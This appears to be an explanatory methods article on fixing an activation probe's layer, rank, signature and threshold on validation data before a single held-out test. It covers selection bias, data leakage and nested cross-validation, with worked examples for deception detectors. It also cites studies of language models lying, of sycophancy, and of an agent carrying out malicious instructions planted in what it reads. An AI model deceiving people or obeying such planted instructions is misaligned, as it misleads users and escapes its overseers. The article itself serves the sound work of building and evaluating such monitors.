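# Fixing layer, rank, threshold and signature on validation data before a held-out test

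## What is chosen, and which data may choose it

An activation detector is a small classifier that estimates whether a text has some property, such as being deceptive. It uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. The model has to compute these anyway, so a detector adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the detectors that Google DeepMind deployed on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

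Anyone who builds such a detector has to choose where in the model to read, how much of the activations to keep, what pattern to score and how high a score should trigger an alarm. Nobody can work out the best choices in advance, so researchers try many and compare them. If they pick the winner and measure its performance on the same data, the published figure tends to be too high. The usual remedy is to make the choices on one set of data, put them in a record that nobody can alter, and then run the detector once on data that played no part in choosing.

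### From text to alarm

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a detector of malicious prompts on small models including Gemma-3-4b-it, which has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per list. A 100-token text therefore produces about 8.7 million numbers in that model, and a detector has to turn them into a single score.

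A simple detector averages the lists at one layer, h₁ to h_T for an answer of T tokens, into one list, z = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. It then measures how far z extends along r chosen directions, which gives a few numbers, u₁ to u_r. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, s = w₁u₁ + … + w_r u_r + b. If s exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm.

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The researcher collects answers labelled "honest" or "deceptive", and a standard procedure called logistic regression adjusts the weights until deceptive answers tend to score high and honest ones low. A cruder method is to subtract the average activation of the honest answers from that of the deceptive ones, and to score new answers by how far they lie along the resulting direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran both methods side by side in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant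 Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Both methods produce a probe without altering the language model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, keeps the model "frozen" and trains only the probe's parameters. There, "frozen" describes the language model, whereas the frozen configuration discussed below is a record of the detector's settings.

### The four choices

The layer determines which stage of the model's computation the probe reads. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that deception probes performed close to chance in the early layers, best in the middle ones and slightly worse towards the end. This narrows the search, but the chosen layer can still vary with what the probe detects. In one 32-layer model, Bajwa and Poesio's procedure selected layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and layer 20 for high-stakes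 conversations.

The rank is the number of dimensions the detector keeps, r in the formula above. A common way to find these dimensions is principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the direction along which the training activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Rank 1 keeps only the first component. A low rank may discard differences that separate lies from honest answers, while a high rank makes it easier for the probe to fit quirks of its training data. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model, which is a reason to try ranks above 1. However, a direction with large variation may be irrelevant to deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the top 100 components at one layer, then searched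 among them for the 8 to 15 on which a probe generalized best to new kinds of deception. On the two harder kinds, taking the same number of top components did much worse.

"Signature" has no settled meaning. Here it means the pattern that the detector scores, which may be a direction in activation space, a set of features or an average over certain tokens. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) uses "conflict signature" for a measure of how badly a model's activations compress into their eight strongest directions. Nyoma calls this measure "residual rank", but it is computed for each answer and is not a setting of the detector. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) uses "signature" for the path that activations trace from layer to layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses it for an ellipse that serves as a geometric fingerprint, identifying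 which model produced an output. Because the definitions differ, it helps to check each study's formula before comparing it with another.

In many studies, choosing the signature means choosing how the detector combines tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried the mean, the maximum, the last token, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest average over a sliding window. The best choice depends on where the evidence is in the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging dilutes the signal and the last token does better. Whether a conversation has high stakes depends on the whole situation it describes, and for that task the probes that use every token did better.

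The threshold turns a score into a decision. Raising it produces fewer false alarms and more missed lies. Unlike the other three choices, it does not change the scores, so a researcher can choose the layer, rank and signature first and set the threshold afterwards.

Real studies often tune other things as well. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) combined each candidate layer with four ways of pooling tokens and three strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small), which makes twelve candidates per layer. A setting is one complete combination of such choices, excluding the threshold. Because the numbers of options multiply, there can be many settings even when each choice has only a few options.

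### Alarm rates and AUROC

Suppose five deceptive answers score 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3, and five honest answers score 8, 5, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5.5, the detector flags three of the five deceptive answers, a true-positive rate of 60%. It also flags one of the five honest answers, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false positive, but the detector then catches only one of the five deceptive answers.

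AUROC summarises the scores without fixing any threshold. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. An equivalent definition is easier to use: AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive answer scores above a random honest one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

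AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive example, S⁻ the score of a random negative one, and a tie counts for half. The ten answers above make 25 pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer with score 9 wins all five of its pairs, those with 7 and 6 win four each, and those with 4 and 3 win three each. That makes 19 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.76. If the answer that scored 4 had scored 5 instead, it would have tied with one honest answer, and the AUROC would be 19.5/25, or 0.78. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the answers backwards.

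AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a poorly placed threshold. Adding 3 to every score in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.76, but the unchanged threshold of 5.5 then flags all five deceptive answers and two of the five honest ones. Good reports therefore give both AUROC and results at a fixed threshold. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its deception probe has AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and catches 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat.

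These figures don't depend on how common deception is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If 10 answers in every 1,000 are deceptive, a detector with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20% raises 6 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

### An invented detector and its four data sets

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented detector that flags deceptive answers from a language model with 32 layers. Its builders consider eight layers (every fourth one, from 4 to 32), three ranks (1, 4 and 16 principal components) and two signatures (the average over the whole answer and the last token alone), which makes 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 settings. The detector uses only the answer's tokens, not the instructions before them, because an instruction to lie would reveal the label. Bajwa and Poesio restrict their deception probes to the answer for the same reason.

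The builders have 3,100 labelled answers, which they divide into four sets.

| Data set | Answers | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,000 | Fit a probe for each of the 48 settings |
| Validation | 400, half deceptive | Compare the 48 settings and choose one |
| Calibration | 300, all honest | Set the threshold for the chosen setting |
| Test | 400, half deceptive | Measure the finished detector once |

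The builders fit the probe's weights, the principal components and any rescaling of the activations on the training set. A probe's performance on its training answers is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, so the builders compare settings on the validation set. That set has 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers, which make 40,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The best settings are layer 16, rank 4 and the whole-answer average, which give the deceptive answer the higher score in 84% of the pairs, an AUROC of 0.84.

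The 0.84 is the best of 48 figures, though, and each of them is partly luck. The best figure usually reflects some good luck as well as real merit, so it tends to be higher than the same choice would score on fresh answers.

The same luck would affect a threshold set on the validation answers. The setting was chosen because it separated those particular answers well, so the honest ones may have scored a little lower than new honest answers will. A threshold set on them could let through more false alarms than the builders intended, so the builders use a separate calibration set. This set needs only honest answers, because the false-positive rate doesn't depend on deceptive ones. If 15 of its 300 answers score above the threshold, for example, the false-positive rate on that set is 5%. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly sets a lie detector's threshold at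 the score that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. Azov and colleagues instead use one validation split to choose their detector's layers, PCA dimension and threshold, then hold them fixed for the test.

The invented detector gets an AUROC of 0.81 on the test set. Its builders can report this as a fair estimate for answers of the same kind, because no test answer influenced the detector. If they had seen the 0.81, tried layer 20 and reported a higher score, the 400 test answers would have served as validation data, and the study would have had no test set left. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the target data to guide their own search for components, so they present its score as an upper bound on what a probe could achieve, not as an unbiased estimate. Researchers can also bias a result without meaning to, if they make each decision in good faith but would have decided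 differently had the data looked different. Statisticians call this problem forking paths.

*12 Learning Phases*, a textbook chapter on statistical learning, warns that authors do not use "training", "validation" and "testing" consistently. McKenzie and colleagues have "development" splits. Bajwa and Poesio have no separate validation set for choosing the layer. They use cross-validation instead, dividing the training data into five parts, fitting on four, scoring on the fifth, and rotating until each part has been scored. Whatever the splits are called, a reader needs to find out which decisions each answer could have influenced.

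### The order of work

The builders of the invented detector proceed as follows.

1. Divide the data, list the 48 settings and write down the rule for choosing among them.
2. Fit a probe for every setting on the training set.
3. Score every setting on the validation set and apply the rule.
4. Set the threshold on the calibration set.
5. Record every choice, with a date, in the frozen configuration.
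6. Run the test once and report the result.
7. Only then try other settings on the test set, and label those results as a sensitivity sweep.

The study's main claim rests on its primary result, which is the result from step 6. In this example, that is the AUROC of 0.81, together with the true-positive and false-positive rates at the recorded threshold. All other results are secondary. The builders might announce some of these before the test, such as a score for the last-token version at layer 16 and rank 4. Secondary results that they think of only after seeing the test results deserve less weight. Neither kind can replace the primary result, even if it turns out better.

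Gao did this in a study of whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in the material it was reading. Before the test, he named a last-token probe as primary and an averaged probe as secondary. The averaged probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts at the tasks, the best figure in that experiment, but Gao kept it as secondary.

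## How much a result gains when the test data choose the setting

The builders of the invented detector ran only one of their 48 settings on the test set. Running all 48 there and publishing the highest score would tend to overstate the detector's performance, even if every calculation were correct.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Each setting has a true AUROC, the value it would get on an unlimited supply of answers of the same kind. A test set gives only an estimate of it, because some settings happen to suit those particular answers and others don't. The test score of setting i is

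Tᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the true AUROC and εᵢ is the error that comes from the particular answers in the test set. Over many possible test sets this error averages out to about zero, so the score of a setting picked in advance is right on average.

The highest of the 48 scores is, on average, above the best setting's true AUROC, unless that setting scores highest on every test set. On any test set, the highest score is at least as high as the best setting's score, and it is higher whenever another setting does better by chance.

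*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simple argument for why this bias is hard to avoid. Suppose K settings are equally good and each score is equally likely to land above or below the true value. The best score is too high unless all K scores land below, so the probability that it is too high is 1 − (½)ᴷ. That probability is 97% with five settings and nearly 100% with 48.

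The size of the excess depends on the standard error, the typical size of εᵢ. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ deceptive and n₀ honest answers, a common approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). If the true AUROC is 0.80 and the test set has 200 answers of each kind, the standard error is about 0.022.

Suppose all 48 settings have a true AUROC of exactly 0.80. Errors of this sort follow a bell curve fairly closely, so about one in 44 is more than two standard errors above zero. About one of the 48 settings should therefore score at least 0.044 too high. The largest of 48 independent errors averages 2.23 standard errors, so the highest-scoring setting should reach about 0.80 + 2.23 × 0.022, or 0.85.

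With only 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, the standard error rises to about 0.045, and the best of 48 settings should show about 0.90 by luck. The share of pairs in the wrong order would appear to fall from 20% to 10%, even though all 48 settings are equally good.

### Settings that share their luck

This calculation assumes that the 48 errors are independent, which they wouldn't be in practice. All 48 settings score the same answers, so an unusually easy set of lies raises every score. Neighbouring layers also have similar outputs, because each layer of a typical language model adds to the previous layer's output rather than replacing it.

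Correlated settings inflate the winner less. If every pair of settings has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the expected best score is

θ + c × SE × √(1 − ρ),

where c is the average of the largest of K independent errors, in standard errors (2.23 for K = 48). The part of the error that all settings share moves the whole field up or down together, and it averages out to zero. Only the part that differs from one setting to the next can help one of them win. With a correlation of 0.64, the square root is 0.6 and the expected excess falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

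The example also assumes that all the settings are equally good, which is when luck raises the winning score the most. If one setting had a true AUROC of 0.90 and the other 47 had 0.75, the better one would win on almost every test set, and its average winning score would be very close to 0.90.

### Why 0.84 became 0.81

The same reasoning applies to the validation score of 0.84, which was the highest of 48. If every setting has a true AUROC of 0.81 and the correlation between settings is 0.64, the highest validation score should be about 0.84. The winning setting should score only about 0.81 on the test data, because the luck that raised its validation score was specific to the validation answers.

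The test score also has error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. With a standard error of 0.022, the true AUROC could reasonably be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.85. Even with a setting chosen in advance, the score would often differ by 0.03 between two sets of 400 answers. A single drop from 0.84 to 0.81 is therefore weak evidence of anything. Selection makes a drop likely, but the score will rise in some properly run studies.

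### Early measurements of the bias

Varma and Simon measured the bias on artificial data whose features had no connection to the class. They were concerned with studies that classify patients from the activity of thousands of genes, where samples are scarce. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random features. Any classifier trained on such data is wrong half the time on new samples.

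In one study, two kinds of classifier were tuned by cross-validation, and the tuning values with the lowest cross-validation error were kept for each data set. That lowest error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other, but both had a true error of 50% on 20,000 new samples. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the selected classifier's cross-validation error was over 20 percentage points below its true error.

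Varma and Simon removed nearly all of the bias with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop tunes the classifier and an outer loop tests it on samples that the inner loop never used. The average error for the first classifier was then 54.2%, slightly too high because each training run had 39 samples instead of 40. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone had already defined the same procedure, and Varma and Simon's paper is important because it shows how large the bias can be in practice.

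Varma and Simon kept the sample size at 40 throughout, but later simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) varied it. Results looked too good only when the validation method pooled training and test data. With nested cross-validation or a separate test set, the average result stayed at chance for every sample size. A small test set makes the result less precise, but biases it upward only if it is also used to choose the setting.

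In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that choosing settings by noisy scores also does real harm. They compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version used one scale for all the input features, while the flexible version tuned a separate scale for each. The flexible version can match the simple one by setting all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse.

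The flexible version did significantly better than the simple one on only one of the 13 data sets, and significantly worse on most of them. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training patients, it scored better on the tuning criterion but had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. It had so many scales to adjust that tuning fitted them to chance patterns in the sample. A detector with many adjustable choices can overfit in the same way, and the validation scores will not show it.

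Cawley and Talbot also tested the practice of tuning once on all the data in a "preliminary study", then splitting the data and evaluating with the tuned values fixed. Compared with tuning afresh inside each split, this lowered the estimated error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two values to tune. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer data set. The three classifiers compared elsewhere in the paper differed by only about 0.2 points on that data set, so a bias of 1.19 points can easily decide which method looks best.

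### The selection penalty in EEG models

Jeon, Cho and Suh (October 2026) measured the effect of layer choice directly in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. They examined models trained on large collections of EEG recordings, which capture electrical signals at the scalp. Much as in probing language models, they averaged the activations over the recording at each layer and fit a logistic regression.

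The project began after a probe at the output of the researchers' own model got an AUROC of only 0.507 in distinguishing two kinds of imagined movement. A probe at an early layer got 0.708. The choice of layer clearly mattered, so the researchers set out to measure how much choosing it on the test data improves a reported result.

For each model and data set, they found the layer with the highest validation score, ŝ, and compared its test score with the best test score at any layer:

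π = max Tₛ − T_ŝ.

They call π the selection penalty. If the layer chosen on validation data scores 0.80 on the test set and the best layer on the test set scores 0.85, the penalty is 0.05.

They computed the penalty for six models (five public ones and their own), each with trained weights and with random weights, on three data sets, for a total of 36 cases. The mean penalty was 0.034 and the largest was 0.191. In 10 cases it was zero to three decimal places.

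Choosing the layer on test data also changed conclusions. Such studies often claim that a middle layer holds more information than the output layer. When the test data choose the layer, the comparison can never contradict this claim, because the output layer is one of the candidates and the best test score is always at least as high as its score. In 9 of the 36 cases, the test-chosen layer beat the output layer, while the validation-chosen layer scored more than 0.01 below it. For a model called LuMamba, on recordings from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, the test-chosen layer beat the output layer by 0.006, but the validation-chosen layer fell short of it by 0.139.

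In 11 cases, a real gap remained under the stricter method. The largest was 0.202, for the researchers' own model on the imagined-movement task. However, the same model with random weights had a gap of 0.183, so nearly all of the advantage came from the model's architecture rather than its training. Choosing the layer on validation data showed that the gap was real, but the random-weights comparison was needed to explain it.

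#### What the penalty contains

The penalty can never be negative, because the layer chosen on validation data is one of the layers from which the best test score is taken. The average penalty would therefore tend to be positive even if all the layers were equally good.

It also mixes two things. On average over many possible test sets,

π = (best test score − true score of the best layer) + (true score of the best layer − true score of the chosen layer).

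The first bracket is luck, the excess derived above. The second is a real loss, which occurs when the layer chosen on validation data is truly worse than another. Suppose the best layer has a true AUROC of 0.82, the chosen layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the highest test score is 0.85. If the chosen layer scores 0.80 on the test set, the penalty is 0.05, of which 0.03 is luck and 0.02 is real loss.

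The two parts call for different remedies. Reporting the test-chosen layer inflates the result by the part that is due to luck. The real loss comes from choosing with limited data, and a larger or more representative validation set would reduce it. The mean of 0.034 includes both parts, so it is not a pure measure of how much test-chosen results exaggerate.

Jeon and colleagues' figures show where the penalty is large, but we cannot use them to separate the two parts. The averages in this table come from their results for individual cases.

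| Data set | Test recordings | Measure | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's patients and healthy people | 159 | AUROC | 0.075 |
| Four kinds of imagined movement | 1,152 | Accuracy | 0.016 |
| Two kinds of imagined movement | 2,600 | AUROC | 0.011 |

Without the Alzheimer's data, the overall mean would be 0.013. The 159 test recordings in that dataset are five-second windows from only four people. Windows from one person resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than 159 independent recordings would. If the windows were independent and evenly divided between the classes, an AUROC near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025. The largest penalty, 0.191, is more than seven times that, so differences between people are a more likely cause than random variation among windows. A layer that works for the people in the validation set may fail for the four in the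 test set, while another layer happens to suit those four.

The choice of layer was unstable on this data set too. Jeon and colleagues measured how much pretraining improved one model's probe and got 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another. Several layers had nearly tied validation scores, and the two runs used different layers.

The researchers adopted the validation rule after seeing their first results, and they describe the study as exploratory. This calls for caution about their conclusions on EEG models, but it matters less for the penalty, which is a simple difference between two scores. For this report, the bigger limits are that the models process brain signals and that more than half of the total penalty comes from five cases, all on the Alzheimer's data.

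### Smaller effects in language models

Two studies of language models found much smaller gains. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the activations of 16 models. They had 800 examples for each of eleven tasks and tried 12 layers per model.

They divided the examples into three parts and chose the layer for each part by its accuracy on the other two. They then compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best layer overall. The difference, averaged over the models, was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. Before running the experiment, they had decided to restate their earlier results if this difference exceeded 0.03 and was clearly larger in deeper models, but it met neither condition.

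Chance alone could have produced larger differences. For a probe with a true accuracy of 80%, 800 examples give a standard error of 0.014, and the best of 12 independent and equally good layers should score about 0.023 too high. The smaller differences in the study are consistent with correlated errors across layers, or with some layers being clearly better than others. However, the measurement may be slightly too low because Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for one part of the data using probes trained partly on that same part. They acknowledge this and did not run a fully nested version.

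Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to find where a language model predicts text badly although its output looks confident. He measured the correlation between the probe's score and the model's prediction error, after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall size of its activations. For each model, he chose a layer using validation data and then measured that layer on a test set.

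Across 12 models, the validation and test figures differed by an average of 4.3%, ignoring direction. The largest change was a fall of 14.1%, from 0.275 on validation to 0.236 on test. The test figure was lower for nine of the models, as it would be if choosing settings on the validation data had inflated the validation figures. But if rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more of the 12 would still fall about 7% of the time.

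Carmichael's gap also differs from the selection penalty because it compares one layer on two data sets, while the penalty compares two layers on one data set. He trained new probes for the test, from different random starting points, and used three per model instead of seven. He attributes the largest fall to this smaller number. Layer choice could have inflated his results only slightly, because the three best layers in each model differed by less than 0.015.

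### What decides the size

The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. This table gives the expected best AUROC when every setting has a true value of 0.80 and the errors are independent.

| Settings tried | 50 + 50 answers | 200 + 200 answers | 800 + 800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

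With 200 answers of each kind, going from 8 settings to 200 only doubles the excess, from 0.03 to 0.06, because each of the first few alternatives adds more than a later one does. Sample size has a stronger effect, since a test set four times as large halves the excess.

For errors that follow a bell curve, there is also a ceiling. The average excess of the best score over the true value of the best setting cannot be more than

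SE × √(2 ln K),

where ln is the natural logarithm and SE is the largest standard error among the settings. This holds for any correlation between the settings and for any spread in their true values. For 48 settings and a standard error of 0.022, the ceiling is about 0.06. A reader can work it out for any report that gives the number of settings and the size of the test set. If a detector's lead over its rival is much larger than the ceiling, this kind of luck is unlikely to explain it.

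The calculation works only if K includes everything the researchers tried. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) describes what happens when a researcher runs 124 variants of a classifier and reports only the best. It distinguishes the bias due to tuning a method from the bias due to choosing among methods, and recommends against reporting only the best result. A team that tries three types of probe at eight layers has 24 candidates, even if its report mentions only one type. Variants tried on the same test set in earlier projects count as well.

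The standard error has to reflect the number of independent cases, as the Alzheimer's recordings show. If 400 answers come from 20 prompts with 20 answers each, answers to the same prompt may be so alike that the test set gives little more information than 20 independent cases would.

Trying all 32 layers of a model instead of every fourth one gives four times as many candidates, but most of the new layers closely resemble one already tried and add little to the expected excess. Changing the signature may add more, because an average over the whole answer and a reading of the last token use different activations, so their errors are probably less alike than those of two adjacent layers.

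The bias does not cancel out when a study compares several methods. Cawley and Talbot examined a widely used shortcut in which researchers tune a classifier on the first five splits of a data set and reuse the median values for all of the splits. The shortcut made results look better than they should, and on five of the 13 data sets it favoured one of two classifiers significantly more than the other. In a further experiment, it raised results most when the tuning was least reliable. Similarly, if a study picks the best of 48 settings for its own detector on the test data but runs a rival at one fixed setting, its own detector would gain an advantage of 0.03 to 0.05 from the selection alone, given 200 answers of each kind and the correlations considered above.

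## Dividing the data so that the validation set can decide

A validation score can guide the choice of setting only if the validation answers are new to the probe. The answers in these studies are often related, because researchers collect several answers to each prompt, add paraphrases, or fill one template with dozens of names. Shuffling the answers and assigning them one by one, the simplest way to divide a data set, can therefore put related answers in both the training and validation sets.

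Suppose the 3,100 answers in the invented study are five answers to each of 620 prompts. If the builders assign each answer to a set separately, about 98% of the test answers will have at least one answer to the same prompt in the training set. The probe could then do well by recognising prompts.

### How a row-by-row split leaks

A model might answer each of four prompts twice, lying both times when the topic is an unpaid invoice or a failed exam, and answering honestly both times when it is a recipe or a train timetable. A probe could then learn which label goes with each topic without learning anything about deception.

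| Split | Training answers | Test answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row | First answer to each prompt | Second answer to each prompt | 4 of 4 |
| By prompt | Both invoice answers, both recipe answers | Both exam answers, both timetable answers | 2 of 4 on average, by guessing |

A leak can also lower scores. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts knowledge stored in a language model. The examples come in nearly identical pairs, one with a conflict and one without. When Yen split the rows at random, many test rows had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance. When both members of each pair were kept in the same set, accuracy at that layer was 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. Yen concludes that accuracy on a leaky split should not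 be used to choose a layer.

Leaks distort the choice between detectors because they raise some detectors' scores more than others'. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested two detectors of false answers on a data set with several questions about each person. One is a small neural network that takes a Llama model's activations as input. The other removes influential words from the prompt and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. Their AUROCs were 0.765 and 0.908 when each person's questions were kept in the same split, but 0.904 and 0.917 when questions were split at random. The random split reduced the second detector's lead from 0.143 to 0.013.

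Some of that change may be because the grouped figures come from five-fold cross-validation and the others from single splits. The paper also gives the first figure as 0.765 in a table but 0.730 in the text. With either value, the leak raised the activation probe's score far more than the competing method's.

### What to keep together

The remedy is to assign whole groups to one side of the split. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman", set in 340 contexts. It keeps each context, and both members of each pair, in a single fold. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, keep all paraphrases of a question together with all the responses to them. Overlap is easy to miss, and Gao's training and test sets share some requests.

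Splitting by prompt supports a claim about new prompts of a familiar kind, but a claim about new kinds of situation requires holding out larger groups. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one of eight scenario types at a time, such as every story set in a company. It runs the Chinese and English versions separately so that a translation of a held-out story cannot appear in the training data. Larger groups leave fewer results to average, and if the eight results vary widely, their average is a poor guide to a ninth scenario type.

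Activations need their own check for duplicates, because different texts can produce the same activations. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, averaged activations over short, templated responses. Some of the averages were identical, and copies appeared in both training and test folds. A probe distinguished two models with an AUROC near 1, even though their extra training had nothing to do with honesty.

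Zolfaghari then put each cluster of copies into a single fold, so duplicates could no longer inflate the score. The probe still scored a misleading 0.99 to 1.00, apparently because the extra training had itself left a recognisable mark on each model.

### Fitting the preprocessing

Before fitting a probe, researchers usually rescale each activation feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The builders of the invented detector compute both numbers on the training set and use the same numbers for all other answers.

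Tong and colleagues refit the scaling and the PCA inside each training fold of their cross-validation, rather than rescaling the whole data set once before dividing it. The danger of letting held-out data influence training is greatest for steps that use the labels. If a researcher picks the 50 features that best separate all the honest answers from all the deceptive ones, and only then splits the data, the held-out answers have already influenced the choice of features. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the resulting bias is worst when samples are small and there are many features and settings to choose from.

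### How many validation answers are enough

With 200 answers of each kind, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.022. Suppose layer 16 has an AUROC of 0.84 on the validation set and layer 20 has 0.83. If the two layers were evaluated on different answers, the standard error of the difference would be 0.022 × √2, or 0.031, which is about three times the 0.01 gap between them.

Both layers score the same answers, however, so much of their luck is shared and cancels out. If their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

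SE × √(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the difference | Answers of each kind needed for a lead of 0.01 to be two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 7,700 |
| 0.64 | 0.019 | 2,800 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 800 |

Pairing helps a lot, but even with a correlation of 0.90 a lead of 0.01 is only about one standard error.

The builders don't need to know the correlation in advance. They can draw prompts from the validation set at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with. They then compute the difference between the two AUROCs on that draw, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The standard deviation of those differences estimates the standard error. They should draw whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Yen resampled by person for the same reason, though this made little difference because the 67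 positive examples came from 63 people.

A validation set may be large enough even if it can't reliably detect a lead of 0.01. If layer 16 is truly better by 0.01 and the correlation is 0.64, it will score higher on the validation set about 70% of the time, and choosing the wrong layer loses only 0.01. If it is truly better by 0.05, it will score higher more than 99% of the time. The builders' 400 answers are enough to avoid a bad layer, but not to show that layer 16 is the best.

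Much smaller validation sets are less reliable. One researcher repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception tests on five smaller models, at first using a single split of a role-playing data set. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. The data set had 203 deceptive dialogues and 84 honest ones, of which about 41 and 17 were in the validation set. With that few dialogues, an AUROC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.03, so this spread is unsurprising.

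The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation, which scores every dialogue once, and kept each dialogue within a single fold. The researcher made this change before testing any probe on a data set other than its own, so those transfer results could not have influenced the decision. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, cross-validation gave 0.9365, just under the minimum of 0.94 recorded beforehand. The researcher reported the shortfall and continued. It means little, because the standard error with all the dialogues is about 0.014.

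### Nested cross-validation for small data sets

Ordinary cross-validation can choose a setting, but the winning score is then too high. A separate test set solves this, but a small study may not have enough data for one. Nested cross-validation uses every answer for both choosing and testing, at different times, and it removed nearly all of the bias in Varma and Simon's simulations. The steps below apply it to the invented detector's 48 settings, using five folds.

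1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining prompts into five inner folds.
3. For each setting, fit a probe on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Rotate through all five and average the scores.
4. Take the setting with the highest average and refit it on everything outside the outer fold.
5. Score that probe on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five results.
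7. To get the detector itself, run steps 2 to 4 on the whole data set.

Each outer fold requires 48 × 5 + 1 = 241 fits, so the estimate takes 1,205 fits over five outer folds, and the final detector takes another 241. A single validation split needs only 48. The full procedure is practical for simple probes, because the language model processes each answer only once and the fits are quick. It may be impractical for a detector that has to run the model many times per answer.

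*Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction* notes in its description of the method that the selected settings may differ between outer folds. The average score across those folds therefore estimates how well the whole selection procedure works, rather than any single setting. If the layers selected in five outer folds are 8, 12, 16, 20 and 28, the data are probably insufficient to identify the best layer.

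According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), nested cross-validation cannot correct wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or an outer split that divides groups. Its estimate is also less precise than the inflated one it replaces. In the experiments of *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024), nested cross-validation gave more trustworthy confidence intervals than ordinary cross-validation, but the intervals were unstable and too cautious on small samples.

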